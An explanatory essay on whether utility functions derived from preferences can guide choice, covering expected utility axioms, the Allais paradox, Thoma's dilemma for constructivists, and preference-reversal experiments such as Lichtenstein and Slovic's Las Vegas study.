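# Constructivism about Utility and Preference: Does Utility Represent Choice or Guide It?

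## How utility is derived from preferences, and what that leaves open

Decision theory studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are not certain what their choices will lead to. Its standard version is expected utility theory, in which each possible outcome has a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. According to the theory, a rational person chooses an option with the highest expected utility.

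Most people have no list of utilities to consult when they are advised to maximize expected utility. Decision theorists usually calculate a person's utilities from her preferences, that is, from how she ranks one option against another. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Thoma explains why this is a problem for the advice. If utility is only a way of writing preferences down, a person with orderly preferences maximizes expected utility just by acting on them, and a person with disorderly ones has no utility function to maximize. How serious this problem is depends on what utility is, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

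### Where the numbers come from

In the first version of the theory, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. This soon led to a problem, which the philosopher Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*. Suppose a lottery pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the average, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much for a ticket. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed that people should instead maximize the utility of their wealth, with every extra dollar adding less utility than the one before. Bernoulli used the logarithm of total wealth as everyone's utility function.

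Later theorists wanted to let utilities differ from person to person and cover outcomes unrelated to money, so they needed a way to find out a given person's utilities. Introspection is a doubtful guide to precise numbers. Vilfredo Pareto and other economists, the "ordinalists", went further and doubted that there were any numbers to find. The textbook chapter *Preference* illustrates their point with drinks. If you choose tea over coffee and coffee over milk, your choices show the order, but not that tea is worth twice as much to you as coffee. Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries as well as among sure things.

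A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a known probability for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the modern statement of the theorem, which has four axioms, or conditions on a person's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
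- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, this does not change when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing, C.

There is also a technical assumption that only the final chances matter to her, so she treats a lottery with another lottery as its prize like a single lottery with the same overall odds. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) point out in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. John Nash and Jacob Marschak were the first to do so.

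For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. Mathematicians call this kind of result a representation theorem. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, they look like those of someone who ranks lotteries by calculating their expected utility, but the theorem does not imply that she calculates anything.

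Suppose a traveller prefers a sea holiday to a mountain holiday, and a mountain holiday to staying at home. She is indifferent between a certain mountain holiday and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of the sea and a 0.3 chance of home. We can choose the two endpoints of the utility scale, so we set the sea at 1 and home at 0. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she is indifferent between the lottery and the mountains, the mountains also have a utility of 0.7.

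We can now compare two further lotteries. One gives her a 0.5 chance of the sea and otherwise home, for an expected utility of 0.50. The other gives her a 0.6 chance of the mountains and otherwise home, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so she prefers the first. This conclusion depends on her indifference at 0.7 as well as her ranking of the three holidays. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit the same ranking, but they would give the mountain lottery the higher expected utility, at 0.54.

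The figure of 0.42 is also a probability of getting the sea. She is indifferent between the mountains and a 0.7 chance of the sea, so by independence she is indifferent to swapping one for the other inside the second lottery. A 0.6 chance of a 0.7 chance of the sea is a 0.42 chance of the sea. She is therefore comparing a 50 percent chance of the sea with a 42 percent chance, with home as the alternative in both cases. If she satisfies the axioms, she already preferred the first lottery before anyone did the arithmetic.

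Multiplying every utility by 10 and adding 5 gives the sea 15, the mountains 12 and home 5. The two lotteries score 10 and 9.2, in the same order as before. Any rescaling of this kind, with a positive multiplier, represents her preferences equally well. It therefore makes no sense to ask how many times more she wants the sea than the mountains, since the ratio was about 1.43 on the old scale and is 1.25 on the new one. Temperature ratios likewise differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Rescaling does preserve relative distances, so the mountains are still seven tenths of the way up from home to the sea.

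The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers could make all the same choices and both get 0.7 for the mountains, even though the sea is a dream come true for one and just "the best of a bad lot" for the other, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The method assumes that a person follows the expected utility rule and infers what she wants from her choices. This reverses the rule's usual use, which is to work out what she should choose given what she wants. *Preference* defends this as ordinary measurement, since measuring any hidden quantity requires an assumption about how it shows itself. But the assumption can be false. A traveller might rank the mountains between the sea and home and still prefer them to every lottery between the two, because she refuses to gamble with her holiday. Her preferences then violate continuity, and the method assigns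 the mountains no number.

Independence fails in a more familiar case, which the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. Many people choose $2,400 for certain over a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people choose a 33 percent chance of $2,500 over a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The two problems differ only in that a 66 percent chance of $2,400, which both options share in the first, becomes a 66 percent chance of nothing in the second. No utility function fits both choices, although many people see nothing irrational in making them.

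In 1954, Leonard Savage derived both a utility function and a person's own probabilities from her preferences among acts, without assuming known probabilities, provided that her preferences satisfy his axioms. The acts can be ordinary ones, such as breaking a sixth egg into an omelette when it might be rotten.

### Choice, preference and utility

The word "construct" appears in several related debates about different things. Economists who accept revealed preference theory define preferences from choices, so to prefer tea to coffee is to choose tea when coffee is also on offer. The theory goes back to a 1938 article in which Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern work on consumers "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". Contrary to the usual picture of Samuelson, Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the young Samuelson was not a committed behaviourist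 and that from about mid-1938 he supported a theory of choice based on ordinal utility.

Most philosophers reject revealed preference theory. Thoma gives two of the reasons: a preference identical with a choice cannot explain that choice, and people sometimes choose against their preferences. Mistaken beliefs are another problem, since someone who takes the apple because she wrongly believes the banana is made of wax has not shown that she prefers apples to bananas. Some philosophers have recently tried to rescue the theory, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out to rebut several of these attempts.

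Constructivism about utility is the claim that utility is nothing more than what preferences define. The name comes from a 1996 paper by the philosopher James Dreier, who defends the view. A constructivist can take preferences to be dispositions to choose or, as most philosophers do, judgements about which option is better. Which she adopts affects how plausible the axioms are. Completeness is almost guaranteed if preferences are choices, because a person who has to choose will choose something. But if they are judgements, she may have no view on whether it would be better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty.

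Psychologists use "constructed preferences" in a different sense, to mean that people often form a preference while being asked for it. This claim is about when preferences form, and it is compatible with any view about utility.

### Is utility defined or discovered, and is it real?

Buchak sorts views about utility by whether preferences define a person's utility function or are only the means of discovering it, and by whether the function corresponds to something in the person's mind, such as the strength of their desires.

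Non-constructivist realists think that utility is a real psychological quantity and that preferences are evidence of it, much as the height of a column of mercury is evidence of temperature. Formalists think that preferences define utility and that it corresponds to nothing further. Functionalists agree with the realists that utility is psychologically real, but they think a mental state is a desire of a certain strength partly because of the role it plays in the person's preferences.

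Other writers draw these distinctions in different terms. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a "mentalistic" interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a "behaviouristic" one, on which they merely represent preferences. He favours the mentalistic interpretation for describing people and thinks normative work needs the behaviouristic one. Buchak also matches Bermúdez's and Zynda's terms to her own.

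| View | Do preferences define utility? | Is utility psychologically real? | Okasha's term | Bermúdez's term | Zynda's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-constructivist realism | No, they reveal it | Yes | Mentalistic | None matched | Strong realism |
| Functionalism | Yes, at least in part | Yes | Mentalistic | None matched | Weak realism |
| Formalism | Yes | No | Behaviouristic | Operationalism | None matched |

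The classifications do not match exactly. Buchak equates Zynda's "weak realism" with the general claim that utility is psychologically real, which non-constructivist realists also accept. She also uses "constructivism" to cover both functionalism and formalism. Thoma counts anyone who takes utility to be psychologically real as a realist, even if they also define it partly from preferences, and reserves "constructivist" for those who see it as a mere theoretical construct. Her claim that constructivists can make little sense of the instruction to maximize expected utility therefore applies to what Buchak calls formalism, but may not apply to functionalism.

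Suppose the traveller's preferences satisfy every axiom, and her desire for the mountains lies nine tenths of the way from her desire for home to her desire for the sea. Yet she is still indifferent between the mountains and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the sea and a 0.3 chance of home. A non-constructivist realist can say that she is undervaluing the mountains, but a formalist cannot, because her utility for the mountains is 0.7 by definition.

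The same difference affects how one reads the rule to maximize expected utility. On what Buchak calls the narrow-scope reading, a person should take the utility function she has and maximize its expectation. On the wide-scope reading, she should have preferences that maximize the expectation of some utility function, which means she should satisfy the axioms. Only the wide-scope reading is open to a formalist, since on his view a person who breaks the axioms has no utility function. Non-constructivist realists can use the narrow-scope reading, and Buchak thinks functionalists often can too. But satisfying the axioms guarantees only that a person maximizes some utility function, so the realist needs a further argument that it is the one she actually has.

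### Interpreting, assessing and guiding

People also use the theory for different purposes, which Thoma separates into interpreting others, judging whether they acted rationally, and deciding what to do oneself.

Ramsey was interested in interpretation because he wanted to measure how strongly people believe things. If someone wants a prize, does not care how a coin lands, and would rather stake the prize on heads than on tails, then she thinks heads more likely. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later built this sort of inference into a general account of how we understand other people. The account requires people to follow the axioms most of the time, though not always. Buchak imagines a person who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50 percent chance of rain, but who once leaves it behind when rain is almost certain. We interpret her preferences as a whole and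 conclude that she finds an umbrella only a moderate burden. Zynda raises a harder problem by describing an agent whose beliefs break the laws of probability and who does not maximize expected utility relative to those beliefs, but whose preferences are the same as those of someone who does, so preferences alone do not settle which description is true of a person's mind.

Judging whether someone acted rationally requires less. She need not have calculated anything, and a formalist can check whether her preferences satisfy the axioms. A theory could work well for this but poorly as a guide to choosing, if people do better in practice with rules of thumb. Some philosophers would judge by a different standard. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Bermúdez's book of that name, raises the possibility that utility measures how good outcomes are, whatever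 anyone prefers. One could then assess choices of a kind the person has never faced. According to the review, Bermúdez objects that people cannot use this relation of betterness in their own practical reasoning.

Using utility to guide one's own choices is the most demanding use, because the numbers have to be available before the choice. Thoma imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has an even chance of being seaworthy. If a year on a sound boat has a utility of 200, a year on a damaged one 20, and staying at home 100, the boat has an expected utility of 110 and is the better choice. If utility is strength of desire, she can get these figures by introspection, provided that introspection is precise enough. If preferences define utility, she has to derive the figures from her preferences about other gambles on the same outcomes, and she must have those preferences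 before she decides about the boat.

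## Can a utility function built from preferences guide choice?

If utilities come from preferences, it is hard to see how they could help with the decision about the boat. Whether Thoma prefers the boat to staying at home is itself one of her preferences, and once she has it she no longer needs the calculation. Thoma turns this into a dilemma for constructivists, a term that in her usage leaves out functionalists. The dilemma has four steps:

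1. A person has a utility function only if her preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If her preferences satisfy the axioms, the act she most prefers already has the highest expected utility. To maximize expected utility, she only has to act on her preferences.
3. If her preferences violate the axioms, she has no utility function, so there is nothing for her to maximize.
4. In neither case does "maximize expected utility" add anything to "do what you prefer".

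The second step depends on completeness, since it assumes that she already ranks the acts she is deciding between. Easwaran (2014) goes further in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, arguing that on the orthodox view people prefer what has the higher expected utility as a matter of conceptual necessity, so doing so cannot also be a requirement on them. On this view, if an adviser's calculation conflicts with your preferences, the adviser has not used your utilities.

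### The Allais choices

The Allais choices are a good test of the dilemma. In the version Thoma gives, a person prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. She also prefers a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

Suppose that some utility function u represents both preferences. Since she prefers the sure million:

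u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves:

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0)

Since she prefers the 10 percent chance of $5 million to the 11 percent chance of $1 million:

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves:

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m)

This contradicts the earlier result, so no utility function fits both preferences.

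A formalist can tell someone with two inconsistent preferences that she has no utility function and that at least one of the preferences has to change. But he can't tell her which one, because he thinks there is nothing more basic than preferences to check them against.

A non-constructivist realist can also say which of her choices was a mistake, given how strongly she desires each outcome. If her desire for getting nothing is 0 and her desire for $5 million is 1, her desire for $1 million lies somewhere in between, whatever she chooses. Suppose it is 0.95. Then she was right to take the sure million, since the gamble is worth only 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.9455. Her mistake was turning down an 11 percent chance of $1 million, worth 0.1045, for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, worth 0.10. If her desire for $1 million is instead 0.85, her mistake was taking the sure million, because the gamble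 is worth 0.8565. The mistake switches from one choice to the other when her desire for $1 million is 10/11, or about 0.91.

A functionalist can give the same advice if her other preferences are coherent enough to determine the figure, but they may not be. If she pays extra for certainty whenever it is available, some of her preferences will imply a higher figure than others, and the functionalist will be in the same position as the formalist.

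All of this assumes that expected utility is the right standard. Allais, who according to Buchak seems to have been a realist about utility, thought that people might also care about how widely the utilities of a gamble are spread. A realist who agrees with him could tell the Allais chooser that she has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory. Buchak has defended a rival theory that leaves part of a person's attitude to risk up to that person.

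### Coherence as an instruction

Constructivists usually answer the dilemma by adopting the wide-scope reading, which requires only that preferences be coherent. This rules out the Allais chooser's combination of preferences. If she keeps her preference for the sure million, she has to take the 11 percent chance of $1 million in the other problem. But she could equally keep her preference for the 10 percent chance of $5 million and give up the sure million.

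Savage faced this choice himself. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais put two such problems to him over lunch at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. Savage's answers violated one of the axioms of his own theory. He later wrote that he still felt the attraction of those answers, but that he had "corrected an error" by keeping the sure prize and reversing his answer to the other problem.

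Numbered lottery tickets make the case for consistency easier to see. Suppose there are 100 tickets, and tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the person picks, which is $1 million in the problem with the sure million and nothing in the other. Tickets 90 to 100 offer the same choice in both problems, between $1 million on all eleven tickets and $5 million on ten with nothing on the last. Anyone who thinks the first 89 tickets should make no difference has to answer both problems the same way. But this argument gives no reason to keep the sure prize, and Savage could have satisfied his axiom by giving it up.

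Dietrich and colleagues make the same point about people whose preferences run in a circle. We can tell which preference to correct only by finding a mistake in how the person formed a particular one. They also discuss the philosopher John Broome's doubt about whether people can reason from believing that rationality requires something to satisfying that requirement. They argue that this doubt doesn't apply to Savage's reasoning, because none of his premises was about what rationality requires. They also discuss a more personal test from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, which counts behaviour as rational for someone if she does not wish to change it after seeing it analysed. By this test, Savage's original answers were irrational for him, but the same answers are rational for someone who hears the analysis and sticks to them.

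One reason to want coherent preferences comes from David Hume, who held that reason cannot condemn anyone's ends, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, asks what "utility" could mean if decision theory is to be a theory of practical rationality. He finds Hume's view very attractive and argues that if it is right, decision theory must play a large part in explaining what practical rationality is. One possible link to constructivism is that if no preference is irrational on its own, rational criticism has to be about how preferences fit together, and a utility function defined from preferences brings in no outside standard.

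It is less clear that Hume's view supports every axiom. Hampton, in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, contrasts two accounts of what the theory is for. David Gauthier took it to express the idea that reason only finds means to ends, while Savage's work suggests a purely formal account of reasoning. Some axioms fit both. Buchak's example is an act that turns out at least as well as another in every circumstance, and better in some. A person who does not prefer it has failed to connect her means to her ends. But neither of the Allais choices involves passing up such an act, so the case against them has to rest on the independence axiom, for which a Humean needs a separate argument.

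According to Thoma, J. David Velleman answers that maximizing expected utility makes a person more intelligible to herself and to others, and that this gives her a reason to do it. A single utility function describes a large set of preferences more simply than a list does. But the Allais choices are already fairly easy to understand in someone who values certainty, so she may gain little by changing them. Intelligibility also gives her no reason to revise one of the two preferences rather than the other.

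In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood asks what authority preferences have over us, given that we can sometimes resist them. He thinks rational choices maximize a certain kind of expected goodness instead. His main argument, though, is that even ideally rational people need not have preferences that a utility function can measure.

### Preferences a person does not yet have

The dilemma assumes that a person's preferences are complete, and real ones are not. Thoma imagines someone who has lived in Germany all her life and has no preference between Nebraska and Wyoming, because the question has never occurred to her. This gives constructivists another reply, which the traveller from the holiday example can illustrate. Her utilities were 1 for the sea, 0.7 for the mountains and 0 for home. Now suppose that she has to choose between two packages:

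| | Chance of sea | Chance of mountains | Chance of home | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| Package B | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.625 |

She may well have no preference between these options until she does the sum. The sum then gives her a reason to choose B, based entirely on comparisons she found easier. In this case the utility function guides her choice, even though it only represents preferences.

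How much this method helps depends on how precise the easy comparisons are. Suppose she is sure only that the mountains are better than a 0.6 chance of the sea and worse than a 0.8 chance. Package A is better if the mountains have a utility of 0.6 (0.58 to 0.55), but package B is better if they have a utility of 0.8 (0.70 to 0.64). Some theorists drop completeness and require only that a person could fill in her missing preferences without violating the other axioms. Thoma points out that there are then usually several ways to fill them in, each with its own utility function. The method also gives little help to the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who has to choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the French Resistance, because he can think for a long time without finding an easier comparison that would settle the choice.

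Formalists face a further problem. Wedgwood notes that, on their view, having a utility function just means having preferences that satisfy the axioms, including completeness, so strictly speaking the traveller has no utility function until her preferences are complete. A realist can allow that she has one before then.

Easwaran raises the different question of why, even if some of a person's preferences are enough to fix her utilities, those preferences should govern the others and not the other way round. This is not much of a problem if the traveller has no view about the packages, because she then has no preference that could conflict with the calculation. But if she finds that she prefers A, she could either give up that preference or keep it and conclude that the mountains are worth less than two thirds to her.

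On Buchak's account, a utility function can guide people whose preferences are mostly coherent. In an example she adapts from Savage, a man buying a car would add $200 to the price for a radio, but if the car came without one, he would not pay $200 to have it installed. If the coherent set of preferences closest to his own ranks $200 above the radio, he counts as wanting the money more, and his willingness to pay extra at the dealer is the exception. On the narrow-scope reading, he should give up that preference. On the wide-scope reading, he can also keep it and change the rest, but he now knows that this would mean changing what he wants.

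This lets a person have a utility function and still fail to conform to it. It works only if utility is psychologically real, since formalists can't appeal to underlying desires. Buchak also leaves open what makes a set of preferences "closest". The closest set could be the one that requires the fewest changes, best preserves the values the person would endorse when clear-headed, or best fits the rest of their psychology, including what they say. If these criteria pick out different sets, the advice will differ too.

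José Luis Bermúdez objects that if utility merely measures preference, it cannot constrain choice in new situations. According to Buchak's review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he has in mind the version on which choices reveal preferences, and he grants that it can guide people to some extent, by requiring their preferences to be consistent. The strength of the objection depends on what is new about the situation. The traveller's utilities applied to the new packages because the holidays in them were not new to her. A desert holiday would have no utility for her until she had compared it with something else, and almost any ranking she gave it would be consistent with her other preferences.

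One could try to avoid the objection by counting only "considered" preferences, on which a person's choices and words agree. Bermúdez replies that this leads to a regress. When a person's choices and words disagree, she has to decide which to endorse, and to do that she would need to know her considered preference between them.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Whether preferences are inconsistent depends on how one describes the options. Broome gives the example of Maurice, who prefers going to Rome to going mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to going to Rome, because Rome bores him. But he prefers going mountaineering to staying at home, because he does not want to be a coward. His preferences seem circular, but the circle disappears if staying at home instead of going to Rome is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going mountaineering.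 Buchak thinks decision theorists should be able to describe Maurice's options this way, since his reasons make sense.

But the same method can remove any inconsistency. Suppose the Allais chooser thinks winning nothing is worse if she has turned down a certain $1 million. Her utilities might be 1 for $5 million, 0.9 for $1 million, 0 for winning nothing without regret, and −0.2 for winning nothing with regret. The certain $1 million then has a higher expected utility (0.9) than the gamble (0.10 + 0.801 − 0.002 = 0.899). The 10 percent chance of $5 million (0.10) also has a higher expected utility than the 11 percent chance of $1 million (0.099), so both of her choices maximize it. If such descriptions are always available, nobody can violate the axioms, and the advice to satisfy them is empty. Thoma doubts that regret or disappointment explains away the Allais choices, and cites a long argument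 by Michael Weber that it does not.

Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defence then depends on whether it is rational for him to care about what he turned down. This restores some force to the axioms, but it brings in a standard from outside Maurice's preferences, which Broome recognizes is contrary to the spirit of Hume's view. Bermúdez objects that using the rule to judge whether people are rational is circular, because one has to know which preferences are rational before applying it.

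Under Dreier's rule, which stays closer to Hume, two outcomes are different if the person actually prefers one to the other. Under Philip Pettit's, they are different if they differ in some property the person cares about. But Maurice can never choose between home-instead-of-Rome and home-instead-of-mountaineering, so his choices cannot show whether he prefers one to the other. Buchak concludes that how far a person can apply such rules to herself depends on how well she knows her own mind. A constructivist who adopts one of them therefore relies on introspection too.

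Pettigrew (2016) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's rival theory can. This helps defend orthodox theory against the charge that it classes reasonable people as irrational. However, the theory can provide less guidance as it accommodates more preferences.

### Utility as strength of desire

The realist avoids the dilemma if people can introspect the strength of their desires. A person may then discover that she has been preferring the wrong act. In the Allais case, she has to know whether her desire for $1 million is above or below 91 on a scale where her desire for nothing is 0 and her desire for $5 million is 100. Few people could say with confidence, and Thoma notes that desires may not be precise enough for the question to have an answer.

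The realist also has to explain why a rational person should maximize the expectation of utility rather than, say, the lowest utility she might end up with. Thoma describes Richard Pettigrew's argument that if utility captures everything a person cares about, it seems reasonable for her to be guided by her best estimate of how much utility each act will bring. A result by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti supports taking the expectation as the best estimate.

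A simplified version of the boat decision shows how the result works. Suppose a year on a sound boat has utility 1, a year on a damaged boat has utility 0, and she thinks the boat has a 0.5 chance of being sound. Her expectation is 0.5, but she cautiously estimates her utility at 0.3. Her inaccuracy is the sum of the squared errors in her probability and her estimate. If the boat is sound, this is 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74. If it is damaged, it is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Had she put both figures at 0.4, the totals would have been 0.72 and 0.32, so she would have been closer to the truth either way. If her estimate equals her expectation, no other pair of figures is closer in both cases.

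A cautious person can accept all of this and still deny that her best estimate should determine her choice, since she may also care about how bad things could get. Pettigrew's premise that utility captures everything she cares about is meant to rule out this reply. But to satisfy that premise, the realist has to count an act's riskiness as part of its outcomes, and then he too needs a rule about how finely to describe outcomes.

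Okasha claims that normative work needs the behaviouristic interpretation, the usual one among economists. The dilemma is a problem for that interpretation, but it is compatible with Okasha's claim if normative work includes justifying the theory and judging people's choices, as well as telling them what to do.

One can argue for Okasha's normative claim from the problem about expectation, though his own argument may be different. Someone who thinks the axioms are reasonable can use the representation theorem to justify expected utility theory without first showing that people should maximize the expected strength of their desires. But the theorem establishes only that her preferences have a certain structure, so the utilities it yields represent her preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, rejects Okasha's view that the mentalistic interpretation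 is better for describing people, and defends the economists' interpretation even for explaining why people choose as they do.

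## Do preferences exist before people are asked for them?

Suppose an adviser asks the traveller what chance of the sea would be just as good as the mountains, and she says 0.7. When he offers her the gamble with a 0.65 chance of the sea, however, she takes it over the mountains. Her answer favours package B, but her choice implies that the mountains have a utility below 0.65, which favours package A. Her answers can settle her utilities only if both ways of asking give the same figure.

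Psychologists use the term procedure invariance for the requirement that equivalent ways of asking for a preference give the same answer. The psychologist Slovic compares it to weighing in *The Construction of Preference*. If you put two objects on opposite sides of a balance, or weigh each separately on a sliding scale, you will find that the same one is heavier. But when people compare two options directly, they often prefer a different one than when they evaluate each separately.

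### The Las Vegas experiment

In the late 1960s, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on gambles depended mainly on the sums of money. This suggested that people might choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* confirmed this in three experiments.

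Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the work on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four players completed 53 games for real money, mostly with chips worth 5 or 10 cents. They first chose between bets in pairs and later put a price on each bet separately. One pair was:

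| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 13.17 − 4.17 = 9 |

The pricing rule gave players a reason to state their prices honestly. A player named the lowest price at which he would sell a bet, and the roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for that amount; otherwise he played it. His price therefore affected whether he sold but not how much he received. If a bet was worth 9 chips to him and he asked for 12, he would turn down an offer of 10 and keep a bet worth less to him.

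Players chose these two bets about equally often, but Slovic reports that they priced the long shot higher about 88 percent of the time. Among those who had chosen the safer bet, the figure was 87 percent, so knowing which bet a player chose barely helped predict which one he would price higher.

Across all the favourable pairs, players chose the safer bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 percent) they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they made the opposite reversal, pricing the safer bet higher, only 10 percent of the time.

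Players might have asked high prices from a habit of bargaining, or because they enjoyed gambling and did not want to sell. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with unfavourable bets, which players would have to pay the dealer to take away. Either motive should have made players reluctant to pay much to get rid of the long shot, but they offered too much. Even when they had chosen the long shot as the less bad of the two bets, 76 percent of the time they offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safer bet.

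These inconsistencies can cost people money. Suppose a person prefers the safer bet to the long shot but values the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 9. Someone could sell her the long shot for 12, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 9. She would be 3 chips poorer without having played either bet.

### Attempts to remove the effect

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they drew up a list of thirteen criticisms and possible flaws. They added special incentives, controlled for the order of the questions, let participants say they were indifferent, and checked for bargaining. They also had economists run the sessions, in case the presence of psychologists made participants behave oddly. To their surprise, the preference reversals remained.

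Other economists raised the payoffs or placed the money on a desk in front of participants. Reversals were somewhat rarer in the desk experiment but still common. They also persisted when participants could trade bets in an experimental market. Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eliminated them in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLMs Choose the Safer Gamble Yet Price the Riskier One*, a preregistered experiment on four models, choices and prices disagreed 48.4 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 percent at the highest, usually in the same direction as in Las Vegas. The models may have learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal, so the experiment is weak evidence about what causes it in people.

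### Why choices and prices disagree

Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but prices the long shot at $12 and the safer bet at $8. If these prices are accurate, her preferences are circular. She prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $12, prefers $12 to $8, and values $8 the same as the safer bet. So either her preferences are intransitive or her prices do not match her choices.

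In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these explanations apart. They picked a sum of money between a participant's prices for the two bets, such as $10 in this example, and asked her to choose between that sum and each bet.

| $10 or the long shot? | $10 or the safer bet? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | $10 | Intransitive preferences |
| $10 | $10 | Price of the long shot too high |
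| Long shot | Safer bet | Price of the safer bet too low |
| $10 | Safer bet | Both prices wrong |

Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. Only 10 percent of them were intransitive, and the other 90 percent violated procedure invariance. Pricing the long shot too high, meaning higher than the person's own choices imply, accounted for nearly two thirds of all reversals. Slovic points out that calling the price too high in this sense does not mean that the choices show the person's true preference.

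The main explanation for the high prices is scale compatibility, the tendency to give a feature more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A price is in dollars, so someone setting one tends to start from the dollars she could win and adjust downwards for the risk, usually by too little. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this by replacing the cash prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. The rate of reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent, which supports the explanation, but the remaining reversals suggest that scale compatibility is not the only cause.

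Scale compatibility also predicts reversals where there is no risk. Tversky and his colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. In a direct choice, 74 percent took the earlier payment, but 75 percent put a higher immediate cash value on the later one.

A different effect appears when people choose between options that differ on two dimensions of unequal importance, such as lives and money. In a 1988 experiment by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, 67 percent of respondents chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that saved fewer at a lower cost per life. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. The programme that saved more lives cost $55 million. If someone answered that it would be as attractive as the other at $40 million, for example, then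 $55 million was too much for her, and she should choose the cheaper programme. Only 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

People give the most important feature more weight when choosing than when matching, which Tversky and his colleagues called the prominence effect. They suggested that "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give for a choice, both to oneself and to others. Matching requires people to fill in a missing figure, so they have to make an explicit trade-off between lives and money. It is far from obvious which answer a government should treat as the public's preference.

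### Three umpires

Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler illustrated what such results might mean with an old joke about three baseball umpires explaining how they judge pitches. The first says, "I call them as I see them." The second says, "I call them as they are." The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

On the "as I see them" view, people have values much as they have a body temperature, and report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. On the "as they are" view, people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. On the third view, people commonly form their values while answering the question. Tversky and Thaler thought the research fitted this third view best, and Slovic agrees.

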